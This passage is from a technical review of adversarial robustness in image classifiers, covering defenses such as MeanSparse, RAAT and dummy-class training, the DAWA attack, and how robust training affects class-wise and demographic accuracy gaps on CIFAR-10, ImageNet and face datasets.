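The team then looked for altered pictures that no longer matched their labels. They also had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, label the pictures. They counted a picture as valid if one person labeled it correctly with high confidence, or if at least two of the four labelers were right. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. Some were too murky to show anything clearly. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced a recognizable object of the wrong class. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

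Three researchers who knew the purpose of the study are a small and unusual sample. The close match between people's accuracy and the predicted ceiling may also be partly luck. Earlier work found that attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary networks, so attacks on an even more robust network might produce a different number of invalid pictures.

Still, the result bears on the dispute over how to define robustness. It suggests that a change of 8/255 can alter the content of about 7% of CIFAR-10 pictures, and that a network that judged those altered pictures as people do would be marked wrong.

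### MeanSparse: filtering out small variations

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, made robust networks more robust without training them further. Each filter inside a network produces values that cluster around an average. Amini and colleagues reasoned that small deviations from this average carry little information about the picture but give an attacker room to work. Their method removes these deviations from a network that has already gone through adversarial training:

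1. Run the training pictures through the network once, and record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each filter's values.
2. Before each activation function, a simple nonlinear step inside the network, replace every value within α · σ of μ with μ itself. Leave all other values alone.
3. Try several values of α, and keep the one that adds the most robustness without noticeably lowering clean accuracy.

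Suppose a filter's values have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and α is 0.25. Every value between 1.75 and 2.25 becomes 2, so an attack that moves a value from 2.1 to 2.2 has no effect. For the networks the team timed, the first step took under two minutes on CIFAR-10 and under two hours on ImageNet.

| Dataset and norm | Clean accuracy, before and after | Accuracy under AutoAttack, before and after |
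|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 93.68% → 93.63% | 73.71% → 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 95.54% → 95.49% | 84.97% → 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ | 75.22% → 75.17% | 42.67% → 44.78% |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 78.92% → 78.86% | 59.56% → 62.12% |

The first row starts from Bartoldson and colleagues' best network. All four results were records when they appeared in 2024, and later results are close to them. On CIFAR-10, the transformer of Wu and colleagues has 0.3 points less robust accuracy but two points more clean accuracy. On ImageNet, the best network that Reznik and colleagues listed in 2026 had 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost the same as with MeanSparse.

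A filter that is too strong destroys useful information. On one ImageNet network, setting α to 0.5 cut clean accuracy from 73.58% to 61.78% and made the network less robust.

MeanSparse's measured gains may also be overstated. Where the filter replaces values with their mean, the gradient is zero, so the method partly hides the gradient from attackers, as Amini and colleagues acknowledge. They report that robustness also improved against black-box attacks, and that an attack designed around the filter removed only a little of the gain. This is much better evidence than most defenses with hidden gradients have had, but the gains are only 1.6 to 2.6 points, so a somewhat better attack could erase them.

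### Web-scale data without adversarial training

Some vision models are trained on billions of pictures from the web. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested whether ordinary training on that scale makes a model robust by comparing 36 models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures. The tests changed colors, overlaid geometric patterns, added objects, applied corruptions such as blur, or showed the object in another style, such as a drawing.

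The main measure was the share of pictures that a model got right at first and wrong after the change. This share was, on average, 3.2 percentage points lower for every tenfold increase in training data. But models trained on more data also tend to be larger. When the team separated the two effects, ten times as much data lowered the share by only 0.5 points, while ten times as many weights lowered it by 12.5. Going from the smallest dataset to the largest would then lower the share by about two points instead of 13.

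Careful selection of training pictures seemed to matter more than quantity. The most robust model, the largest version of DINOv2, was trained on 142 million selected pictures and failed on 10.3% of test pictures. Two models trained on about 155 times as many pictures nearly matched it.

These tests don't show that a model can resist an attacker, because Zimmerli and colleagues fixed the changes in advance or drew them at random instead of searching for the change that would most harm a given model. Under such a search at 4/255, an ordinary version of CLIP, trained on 400 million pictures, got none right. Adversarial training is still needed, although more data has reduced its cost.

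### Combining a standard and a robust network

Another approach accepts that one kind of training produces accurate networks and another produces robust ones, and tries to combine the two. The simplest way is to run both networks on each picture and mix their probabilities:

mixed probability = (1 − w) · standard + w · robust

Suppose the robust network's weight, w, is 0.6. On a clean picture of a cat, the robust network gives "dog" 0.5 and "cat" 0.3, while the standard network gives "cat" 0.99. The mixture gives "cat" about 0.58 and "dog" about 0.30, so the standard network's output corrects the robust network's mistake.

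Under attack, the standard network may give a wrong answer with complete confidence, which adds 0.4 to that answer's mixed score. The right answer still scores higher if the robust network's confidence in it exceeds its confidence in the wrong answer by more than 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Mixing therefore works well only if the robust network is much more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. MixedNUTS, a method from 2024, widens this difference by reshaping the scores before mixing them, and needs no retraining. Mixing still loses some robustness in exchange for clean accuracy, because attacks can succeed on some pictures that the robust network alone would get right with little confidence.

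*Generalist++* combines the weights of two networks, instead of their answers, into a single network of the usual size. One network trains on clean pictures and the other on adversarial examples, each with its own settings. After every update, the method moves a third set of weights slightly toward a blend of the two. Later in training, both networks periodically restart from this third set, which keeps them from drifting too far apart.

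Compared with plain adversarial training, this improved both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 84.32% to 89.09% on clean images and from 44.37% to 46.07% under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 60.10% to 62.97%, but robust accuracy barely changed, from 23.87% to 23.96%.

Another method trains one network on both goals at once by averaging the clean and adversarial losses. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* that a fixed average works badly because the two gradients often point in conflicting directions. If the gradients are equally long and the cosine of the angle between them is c, a small gradient step on the average loss lowers each loss by only (1 + c)/2 times as much as a step on that loss alone at the same learning rate. When c is −0.8, each loss falls by only a tenth as much.

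Xue and colleagues found that the gradients of the clean and adversarial losses conflict more as the perturbation budget grows. Their method adjusts the balance between the two losses based on how strongly the gradients conflict. They report a consistently better trade-off than with a fixed average, both when training from scratch and when fine-tuning a small part of a pretrained network.

### A dummy class for attacked pictures

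In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) dropped the requirement that a network give a clean picture and its attacked version the same label. They had noticed that up to 40% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 defeated every training method they tried. Their method, DUCAT, adds a dummy class for each real one, so a network with ten classes has twenty outputs. During training, a clean picture of a cat should mostly go to "cat" and an attacked one mostly to "dummy cat". In use, the program converts "dummy cat" back to "cat".

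Dummy classes appeared to improve both clean accuracy and robustness by a large margin. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training had 82.92% clean accuracy and 46.74% accuracy under AutoAttack. With dummy classes, it had 88.81% and 58.61%.

*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) showed that most of this robustness was an illusion. Suppose a picture of a cat has scores of 6 for "cat", 5 for "dummy cat" and 3 for "dog". A standard attack alters the picture to make any other class score higher than "cat". "Dummy cat" is the closest, so the attack raises that score, but the program then converts "dummy cat" back into "cat". The attack has used up the change it is allowed to make without causing an error.

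An effective attack has to lower both cat scores until a different real class overtakes them. It should therefore try to make this quantity negative:

max(score of "cat", score of "dummy cat") − highest score of any other class

DAWA attacks both scores together and adjusts the weight on each during the attack. It cut the defended network's accuracy under attack from 58.61% to 29.52%. Other runs in the paper gave 35.60% with 100 steps and 26.42% with 1,000. All three results are well below the 46.74% of plain adversarial training, so the dummy classes raised clean accuracy by about six points but reduced robustness by much more.

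An attacker who knows the defense can take DUCAT's conversion step into account, although the DUCAT paper suggested that running this step outside the network would further hinder real attackers. AutoAttack missed this weakness because all the attacks in its fixed set aim at the wrong target.

### Robust Alignment

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) first tested weaker attacks on training pictures close to the decision boundary, defined as those that an attack of 0.8/255 could push across it. Weakening the attacks on these pictures during training hardly changed the network's robustness, and at a suitable strength it raised clean accuracy. Weakening them on the other pictures made the network much less robust.

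Their method, RAAT, therefore uses weaker attacks on pictures near the boundary. It also adds a second term to the loss, which works as follows:

1. Make two ordinary variations of a picture, for example by cropping it differently.
2. Attack both variations, and blend the two attacked pictures.
3. Train the network so that its prediction for the blend matches the same blend of its predictions for the two unattacked variations.

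The purpose is the steady change in the network's internal response that Wang and Liu had proposed. The table shows results for a ResNet-18, with clean accuracy first and accuracy under AutoAttack second. Cons-AT is an older method that asks for similar predictions on attacked variations of the same picture, and RAAT++ is a version of RAAT with a more elaborate loss:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
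|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 82.92% / 46.74% | 56.56% / 25.02% | 46.32% / 17.07% |
| Cons-AT | 83.42% / 47.72% | 58.53% / 25.39% | 46.54% / 17.60% |
| RAAT | 83.69% / 47.94% | 58.53% / 25.65% | 46.77% / 17.88% |
| RAAT++ | 79.70% / 47.50% | 53.12% / 25.32% | 41.69% / 17.21% |

RAAT improves on plain adversarial training in every column, by up to two points. Its lead over Cons-AT is at most 0.3 points, about the same as the variation between training runs. RAAT++ does better than RAAT under PGD but worse on both measures under AutoAttack.

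### Which gains hold up?

A method can look like progress on both measures because its baseline is weak. Weight averaging, a cheap addition to adversarial training, makes a good check. Wang and colleagues list plain adversarial training with weight averaging on CIFAR-10, along with a version of RAAT that also uses it. These two rows are for a close variant of ResNet-18, and the other two are for ResNet-18 itself:

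| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, with weight averaging | 83.50% | 49.89% |
| RAAT, with weight averaging | 82.76% | 51.65% |
| *Generalist++* | 89.09% | 46.07% |
| Dummy classes, under DAWA | 88.81% | 29.52% |

Compared with this baseline, none of the three methods improves both measures. RAAT gains 1.8 points of robustness and loses 0.7 points of clean accuracy. *Generalist++* gains 5.6 points of clean accuracy and loses 3.8 points of robustness. Either may suit some users, but both seem to exchange one measure for the other without easing the trade-off. Dummy classes are a worse choice than *Generalist++*, which has slightly higher clean accuracy and far higher robustness. Generated pictures, by contrast, raised both measures by several points.

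Few of these methods have been tested on ImageNet. The experiments with generated images used the two CIFAR datasets, and those with dummy classes and RAAT used nothing larger than Tiny-ImageNet. Exceptions include MeanSparse and *Generalist++*, which were both tested on ImageNet under AutoAttack. MeanSparse raised robust accuracy there by 2.6 points but did not change clean accuracy.

*Generalist++* raised both clean and robust accuracy in its ImageNet tests. A ResNet-50 went from 64.02% to 65.48% on clean images and from 34.96% to 35.88% under AutoAttack. A wider network went from 68.46% to 68.92% and from 38.14% to 39.60%. The tests used 5,000 images, so chance could explain part of these small gains. Even if the gains are entirely real, the method recovered at most 1.5 points of clean accuracy, while the average robust ImageNet model in *VanillaBench* trails its standard counterpart by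 8.5 points.

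## Does robust training protect some object classes less than others?

Yes, a typical adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network withstands attacks on about two-thirds of car pictures but only about one-sixth of cat pictures, even though it trained on equal numbers of both. Standard networks also make more mistakes on cats than on cars, so on clean pictures adversarial training mostly widens an existing gap.

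### Cats and cars

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, gave the first full account of this problem. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD at 8/255 and measured each class separately. By their summary, the network had 93% clean accuracy and 67% robust accuracy on cars, but only 65% and 17% on cats. Their detailed results, converted here from error rates, differ from the summary by about a point:

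| Class | Clean, standard training | Clean, adversarial training | Under 20 steps of PGD, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Truck | 95.7% | 90.5% | 57.7% |
| Plane | 96.0% | 88.3% | 55.1% |
| Horse | 94.8% | 90.2% | 53.0% |
| Frog | 94.9% | 87.4% | 48.5% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Bird | 93.6% | 76.7% | 31.6% |
| Deer | 93.9% | 79.2% | 25.3% |
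| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |
| *Average* | *94.2%* | *83.8%* | *44.7%* |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points on cars and 23.5 on cats, so the accuracy gap between the two classes grew from 9.5 points to 28.7. Under attack, the gap was 48.4 points, of which 28.7 came from images the network misclassified even without an attack and 19.7 from images it misclassified only when attacked.

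The four vehicle classes and horses are the best protected, with an average robust accuracy of 58%, while the other five classes average 31%. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) divides CIFAR-10 into the same five easy and five hard classes, and *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) also names cats and deer as the most vulnerable.

Clean accuracy is an imperfect guide to which classes are fragile. The adversarially trained network recognizes deer more accurately than dogs, but it withstands fewer attacks on deer. This can happen because, as *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) explains, a classifier can be equally accurate on several classes even when the images in one of them lie much closer to the decision boundary, where a small change is enough to cause an error.

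Xu and colleagues found similar gaps with a larger network, L2 attacks and randomized smoothing, and on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images. The larger network lost 14.6 points of clean accuracy on cats instead of 23.5, but its robust accuracy was still 22.8% on cats and 70.7% on cars. On SVHN, robust accuracy was 61.2% for the digit 1 and 26.3% for the digit 8.

TRADES did not remove the gap either. Raising β from 1 to 6 increased average robust accuracy from 42.3% to 50.7% and worst-class robust accuracy from 15.3% to 22.4%. But clean accuracy fell by 5.0 points on average and by 7.9 points for the worst class.

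Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, found the same pattern with a different network, ResNet-56. After standard training, clean accuracy on the worst CIFAR-10 class was about 9 points below the average. After adversarial training, the worst class was about 30 points below the average in clean accuracy and more than 30 points below in robust accuracy.

They also checked whether the weak classes depend on the choice of network. For each standard network, they measured how far each class was above or below the average, then compared these patterns across networks using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same pattern. The similarity was above 0.93 for every pair of networks on CIFAR-10 and above 0.88 on ImageNet. Changing the optimizer or the learning-rate schedule had little effect. The weakness therefore seems to come mainly from the images.

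Benz and colleagues suggest that a class is weak when another class looks like it. Their CIFAR-10 network often mistook cats for dogs and dogs for cats, at similar rates. On CIFAR-100, it confused different kinds of people with one another but almost never with reptiles. The idea is plausible, but it doesn't explain why deer are more fragile than dogs.

### Why the boundary moves toward the harder class

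Xu and colleagues also studied a simple model in which one class is harder because its members vary more. Suppose each input is a single number. The easy class has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the hard class has a mean of +2 and a standard deviation of 2. The two classes are equally common. The classifier picks a threshold t and assigns every input above it to the hard class.

If the means are −m and +m, and the standard deviations are σ and Kσ, the threshold with the fewest errors is:

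t = K · √( 4m² / (K² − 1)² + 2σ² ln K / (K² − 1) ) − m · (K² + 1) / (K² − 1)

In the example, K is 2 and σ is 1. Standard training uses m = 2, which puts the threshold at −0.34. An attacker with a budget of 1 can move every input in the easy class up by 1 and every input in the hard class down by 1. Robust training therefore solves the same problem with m = 1, which moves the threshold to +0.24, closer to the center of the hard class.

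The threshold moves because the attack makes the classes overlap more. The easy class is more compact, so its inputs are packed more densely near its center. As the two centers get closer, moving the threshold toward the hard class prevents more errors on easy inputs than it causes on hard ones.

The table shows the resulting accuracies. The attacker always has a budget of 1, and only the training budget changes:

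| Training budget | Easy class, clean | Hard class, clean | Easy class, attacked | Hard class, attacked | Average, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 95.2% | 87.9% | 74.5% | 74.9% | 74.7% |
| 0.5 | 97.2% | 85.1% | 82.1% | 70.6% | 76.3% |
| 1 | 98.7% | 81.1% | 89.2% | 64.8% | 77.0% |

Robust training raises average accuracy under attack by 2.3 points, but does so by giving up accuracy on the hard class, which falls by 10 points under attack. The gap in clean accuracy between the classes grows from about 7 points to nearly 18, although average clean accuracy falls by less than two points. Xu and colleagues built the model to test whether a growing gap is just a side effect of a worse average, and these results show that it is not.

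Xu and colleagues proved that the boundary moves in this direction for any number of such features, provided the attacker's budget is smaller than each feature's mean. In this model, though, the easy class gains clean accuracy, whereas every CIFAR-10 class lost some. They therefore added many weak features that the attacker can reverse, as in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. Both classes then lose clean accuracy, and the hard class loses more.

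Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, studied two classes with equal spread. If the classes are also equally common, robust training lowers clean accuracy by the same amount for both, and no gap appears. If one class is more common, robust training widens the accuracy gap, to the disadvantage of the rarer class.

The effect can be large. In one of their examples, inputs from one class have four strong features with mean 1 and 48 weak ones with mean 0.5. The other class has the same means with opposite signs, and every feature has variance 1. One class is about 7.4 times as common as the other. The best standard classifier mislabels less than 0.1% of either class. The best robust classifier for an L∞ budget of 0.75 ignores the weak features and mislabels half of the rare class's clean inputs. An attack can reduce each strong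 feature's mean from 1 to 0.25, which leaves so little evidence that the classifier heavily favors the common class.

Hu and colleagues also found that robust training doesn't always widen the gap between the common and the rare class. When they repeated the analysis with a distribution in which extreme values are much more common, robust training narrowed the gap if the classes were far enough apart. If one class was common enough, the standard and robust classifiers both gave its label to every input, so the gap was the same for both.

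CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so class frequency can't explain the gaps between its classes. Unequal spread could explain them, but all these results are for linear classifiers and simple distributions. They show how robust training can hurt a harder class, but they don't prove that this is what happens to CIFAR-10's cat class.

### Larger training budgets

In the two-class example, a larger training budget makes the hard class less robust. Ma, Wang and Liu (2022) looked for the same effect in real networks in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*. They trained three network designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with L∞ budgets of 4, 8, 12 and 16/255, then attacked them with FGSM, PGD and C&W at budgets of 16/255 or 20/255, at least twice the usual size.

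They measured disparity by the variance of robust accuracy across classes. The table gives its square root, the standard deviation, for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 under FGSM at 16/255:

| Training budget | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship | Average of all classes | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12.0% | 17.5% | 39.9% | 34.2% | 28.9% | 11.1 points |
| 8/255 | 10.9% | 16.7% | 49.6% | 53.5% | 37.7% | 15.4 points |
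| 12/255 | 8.9% | 13.7% | 50.4% | 60.4% | 39.4% | 17.7 points |
| 16/255 | 7.8% | 13.7% | 51.4% | 62.4% | 41.3% | 19.7 points |

Training with perturbations of up to 16/255 instead of 4/255 raised average robust accuracy by 12 points, but this average hides large differences between classes. Robust accuracy rose 28 points for ships and fell 4 points for cats.

The variance also rose with the training budget for the other networks and attacks, but this is weaker evidence of a cost than it seems. Under 20 steps of PGD at 16/255, the ResNet-50 trained at 4/255 had an average accuracy of 3.3%, so nearly every class was close to zero and the classes could not differ much. As the average rose to 23.9%, the standard deviation rose from 2.6 to 12.4 points but fell from 79% to 52% of the average. The falling accuracy on cats is better evidence of a cost, though it was measured with FGSM, a weak attack.

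Ma and colleagues also proved a corresponding theorem for linear classifiers and two classes with bell-shaped distributions. The variance of robust accuracy between the classes rises with the training budget if one class has at least as large a spread as the other and is less robust from the start. The two-class example above does not meet the second condition because the more spread-out class starts 0.4 points ahead, so the gap shrinks to zero before it grows.

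Another of their theorems states that, under certain conditions, adversarial training always gives a larger variance than standard training. Hu and colleagues found serious errors in its proof, including a final inequality that fails for small budgets. The experiments don't depend on that theorem.

In *Class-wise Training Dynamics and Fairness in Adversarially Robust Models*, Ahn trained a small ResNet-9 on CIFAR-100 with perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 16/255 and attacked every version at the usual 8/255. The spread in accuracy between classes grew with the training budget, both on clean images and under attack. Raising the budget above 8/255 increased this spread but barely improved average robust accuracy.

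Adversarial training affected chairs and foxes differently. Clean accuracy on chairs stayed close to a standard network's even after training at 16/255. On foxes, clean accuracy fell below 20% as the budget grew, and robust accuracy stayed below 5% at every budget. Robust overfitting was part of the problem. After training at 1/255, the network withstood attacks on more than 80% of its training pictures of foxes but on none of the test pictures.

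### GF-Score

Most of these studies tested a few networks that the researchers had trained themselves. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, compared 22 published models from RobustBench: 17 for CIFAR-10 under L2 attacks and five for ImageNet under L∞ attacks. They ran no attacks. Instead, they gave each picture a score based on how confident the model is in the correct class:

g(x) = √(π/2) · max( p_correct − p_next, 0 )

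Here p_correct is the model's confidence in the correct class and p_next is its highest confidence in any other class. If these are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is about 0.50. A wrong answer scores zero. The score is a certified lower bound on the L2 size of the change an attacker would need to make to a picture to alter the model's answer. The score for class k, Ωₖ, is the average over the pictures in that class.

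Shah and colleagues summarized the class scores with four measures. The examples are for a WideResNet that scores 0.628 on cars, 0.242 on cats and 0.483 on average:

- The Robustness Disparity Index (RDI) is the highest class score minus the lowest, max Ωₖ − min Ωₖ. Here it is 0.385.
- The Normalized Robustness Gini Coefficient (NRGC) adapts a common measure of income inequality. It is Σᵢ Σⱼ |Ωᵢ − Ωⱼ| / (2K²Ω̄), where K is the number of classes and Ω̄ their average score. Zero means perfect equality, and this model's value is 0.135.
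- Worst-Case Class Robustness (WCR) is the lowest class score, min Ωₖ, or 0.242.
- The Fairness-Penalized GREAT Score (FP-GREAT) is Ω̄ − λ · RDI. With λ = 0.5, it is 0.483 − 0.5 × 0.385, or about 0.291.

Cats had the lowest score in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models, and dogs had the lowest in the other four. Cars had the highest score in ten. The models were trained with many methods, which supports the finding of Benz and colleagues that the images mainly determine which classes are weak.

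Shah and colleagues also report that more robust models tend to be more uneven. Their published results for the 17 CIFAR-10 models support this when unevenness is measured by the RDI, which has a rank correlation of 0.90 with the average score. But the correlation for the NRGC is −0.81, so higher-scoring models tend to be more even relative to their average score. Their worst class also tends to score higher. A model can have a larger gap between cats and cars while protecting both better, and whether that counts as less fair depends on the measure.

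The scores also depend on a model's confidence, which can differ greatly between models that withstand about the same number of attacks. Two of the CIFAR-10 models have robust accuracies of 73.7% and 72.9% on RobustBench, but average scores of 0.105 and 0.488. The less confident model has the smallest RDI of all 17 models (0.11) and the more confident one has the largest (0.43), but the NRGC puts the two in the opposite order. The RDI's rank correlation with the average score is 0.90, but its rank correlation with average robust accuracy from RobustBench is about 0.60. So although GF-Score is a quick way to find weak classes, it can't replace measuring each class's accuracy under attack.

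On ImageNet, all five models had an RDI between 1.13 and 1.23, close to the maximum of 1.25. With 1,000 classes, a model nearly always handles at least one almost perfectly and barely recognizes another. Two of the models scored 0.000 on their worst class.

### Does robust training create the gap or widen it?

After standard training, Xu and colleagues' network mislabeled 11.3% of cats and 1.8% of cars, a sixfold difference that looks small only because both error rates are low. These results don't support their claim that the disparities are "originally negligible in natural training", their term for standard training.

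The ten classes also stayed in nearly the same order of clean accuracy. The correlation between their rankings before and after adversarial training is 0.94, and the four hardest classes kept the same positions. Clean accuracy after standard training predicts the ranking under attack, with a correlation of 0.93.

Adversarial training multiplied the network's average clean error by 2.8. If it had multiplied every class's error by that amount, the network would have mislabeled 31.7% of cats and 5.1% of cars. It actually mislabeled 34.8% and 6.1%, so proportional growth accounts for nearly all of the gap in clean accuracy between the two classes. But the growth varied by class, with errors rising 3.6-fold on birds and only 1.8-fold on ships. On SVHN, errors rose 3.2-fold on the digit 8 and 2.3-fold on the digit 1, so error grew more on the harder digit even in relative terms.

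The original gap is easier to see on CIFAR-100. Ahn's standard network classified 91% of pictures correctly in its best class and 39% in its worst. After PGD training, the figures were 87% and 1%. Ahn concludes that some classes are harder to learn than others, and that adversarial training magnifies those differences. This is consistent with the bell-shaped models of Xu, Hu and their colleagues, in which robust training widens a gap only if the classes already differ in spread or frequency.

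Under the usual attack, a standard network has 0% accuracy on every class, so adversarial training creates a gap in robust accuracy rather than amplifying an existing one. It protects some classes much more than others, though it left no CIFAR-10 class with lower robust accuracy than standard training did. Robust accuracy rose from 0% to 65.7% for cars but only to 17.3% for cats, the smallest gain of any class. Cats also lost the most clean accuracy.

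### Why an average hides the risk

Xu and colleagues' network has an average robust accuracy of 44.7%, so an attacker who picks pictures at random succeeds 55% of the time. An attacker who can choose the class would choose cats and succeed 83% of the time. Benz and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose vision system is robust on average but weak at recognizing people. An attacker would target that weakness.

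The average can mislead even if the attacker can't choose the class, because it weights every class equally, as if all were equally common, as they are in CIFAR-10. On an equal mix of cat and dog pictures, the same network would have a robust accuracy of about 25% if it could still give any of its ten answers. A developer therefore needs the figures for each class, weighted by how often the class will appear and how much harm a mistake would do.

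When there are many classes, a model can have a respectable average robust accuracy and still leave a class with no protection. Ahn's PGD-trained network averaged 22.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, but its best class reached 65% and its worst 0%. Reporting worst-class robust accuracy would show this, though the measure is noisy because each class has only 100 test pictures.

The most vulnerable class can also change with the kind of disturbance. Benz and colleagues found that it was cats under adversarial attack but dogs under most natural corruptions, such as frost. Giving extra protection to the class that does worst in one test may therefore leave another class vulnerable.

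## What does robust training do to groups of people and underrepresented subgroups?

Adversarial training can leave some people far better protected than others. It can also make a network depend more on backgrounds and other cues that fail for minority subgroups. But there is very little direct evidence on what it does to demographic groups in pictures, partly because studies often run together three different claims:

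- Some groups are easier to attack than others, even in networks with standard training.
- Adversarial training widens the accuracy gap between groups on clean pictures.
- Adversarially trained networks protect some groups less than others under attack.

Any of these could be true without the others.

### Are some groups easier to attack?

*Fairness Through Robustness* looked for differences between groups in pictures of faces. It defines a classifier as having "robustness bias" if one group's pictures lie significantly closer to the decision boundary, or significantly farther from it, than everyone else's.

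As with object classes, equal accuracy can hide this bias. In the paper's toy example, two classifiers label the same points with perfect accuracy. An attacker with a certain budget can push 70% of the round points but only 30% of the crosses over the first classifier's boundary, and 30% of each over the second's.

To measure the bias for a group P, the team computed the share of its pictures that the model classifies correctly and that lie more than a distance τ from the boundary. They plotted this share for every τ, took the area under the curve, and compared it with the area for everyone outside the group:

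σ(P) = (area for P − area for the others) / area for the others

If the area is 0.08 for the group and 0.10 for the others, σ is −0.2, and the group is less robust than the others. The curve starts at the group's clean accuracy, so lower clean accuracy also lowers the group's score.

A formula gives the exact distance for a linear model. Nobody can compute it for a deep network, so the team estimated it from both sides:

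- The DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner attacks look for a small L2 change that alters the answer. The boundary can be no farther away than the change they find, which gives an upper bound.
- Randomized smoothing, the certified defense described earlier, gives a lower bound. Strictly, the bound applies to the noise-averaged version of the network and not to the network itself.

The team checked these estimates against exact distances in linear models for 151 groups, most of them object classes. Each attack gave the same direction of bias as the exact calculation for 125 groups, and smoothing did so for 101. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the smoothing estimates are fairly weak evidence.

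In the main test, networks predicted a person's age group from pictures in UTKFace, a collection of faces labeled by age, gender and race. Every network was less robust on pictures labeled "Black" than on the rest, and more robust on those labeled "Asian". For some other groups, the result depended on the network. The linear model showed a clear bias against Black people but not against women.

Age may explain some of the racial difference. Pictures of children up to 15 were more robust, and those of people aged 40 to 60 were less robust. The measure doesn't control for age, so a racial group with more pictures of children would look better protected even if the network treated people of the same age alike regardless of race.

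All these networks had standard training, so the results support the claim that some groups are easier to attack, but they don't show whether adversarial training widens or narrows the gap.

### Backgrounds and other spurious features

Adversarial training could widen gaps on clean pictures by changing which features a network relies on. A spurious feature goes with the label in most training pictures but doesn't determine it. In Waterbirds, a standard test set, 95% of the training pictures show water birds over water or land birds over land. A network can do well on these by relying on the background, but it will fail on the minority of pictures where the background doesn't match the bird. Networks trained to detect pneumonia have similarly relied on markings specific to one hospital and done poorly on patients from others.

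Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi argued in 2022, in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, that adversarial training can, depending on the norm, increase a network's reliance on background features, such as a lake behind a bird. The training steers networks away from patterns that are easy to alter, and a lake is hard to alter with tiny pixel changes.

They started with linear regression. The output depends only on core features, and the spurious features are merely correlated with them. If the model has weights θ, the worst squared error that an attacker with budget ε can cause is:

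( |y − θ·x| + ε · ‖θ‖ )²

The measure of the weights' size, ‖θ‖, depends on the attack. It is the largest absolute weight for an L1 attack, the Euclidean length for an L2 attack, and the sum of the absolute weights for an L∞ attack.

Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature are nearly always equal. A model can then put all its weight on the core feature or split it between the two, and its clean predictions hardly change. The table shows how far an attacker with a budget of 1 can move the prediction:

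| Weights | L1 attack | L2 attack | L∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core 1, spurious 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Core 0.5, spurious 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Core 0.5, spurious 0.17, with spurious values three times as large | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.67 |

Using the spurious feature makes the model more robust to L1 and L2 attacks, because the attacker has to spread a limited budget over more features. An L∞ attacker can change every feature by the full amount, so splitting the weight equally doesn't help. A spurious feature with a larger scale, as in the last row, does help against L∞ attacks because the model can use it with a smaller weight.

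Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern with two core and three spurious features. Larger L1 and L2 budgets made the model rely more on the spurious features, while L∞ training did so only when those features had a larger scale. When they added noise that broke the correlations, performance fell more for models that used all the features than for models that used only the core ones.

The image tests compared ordinary ResNets with 20 ResNets adversarially trained on ImageNet, ten with L2 attacks and ten with L∞ attacks. One test pasted objects onto backgrounds from either another picture of the same class or a random picture, and measured how much accuracy fell with the random backgrounds. The other test, on Waterbirds, retrained only the last layer of each network and measured the accuracy gap between birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds.

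| Networks with a larger gap than an ordinary network | L2-trained | L∞-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Objects on random backgrounds | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

In the random-background test, a ResNet-50 trained with an L2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50. The evidence for this effect is strong for L2 training but largely inconclusive for L∞ training, which most robust models use.

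Robust networks are less accurate overall, which could by itself explain some of their bad results on unusual pictures. Moayeri and colleagues therefore divided each network's accuracy on harder test sets by its accuracy on ImageNet. This ratio was about the same for robust and ordinary networks on images with blur, noise and similar corruptions, which leave the background in place. On ObjectNet, it was lower for the robust networks. But ObjectNet changes the viewpoint and rotation of objects as well as the background, so backgrounds may not explain the whole difference.

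They also showed that a spurious feature can raise robust accuracy. They gave most CIFAR-10 pictures from five classes a slight red tint and most from the other five a green one. The more closely the tint matched the class, the more attacks the network withstood, as long as the test pictures were tinted the same way. High average robust accuracy can therefore come partly from a shortcut that fails for the minority of pictures that don't fit the pattern.

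### When perturbed training data helps the minority

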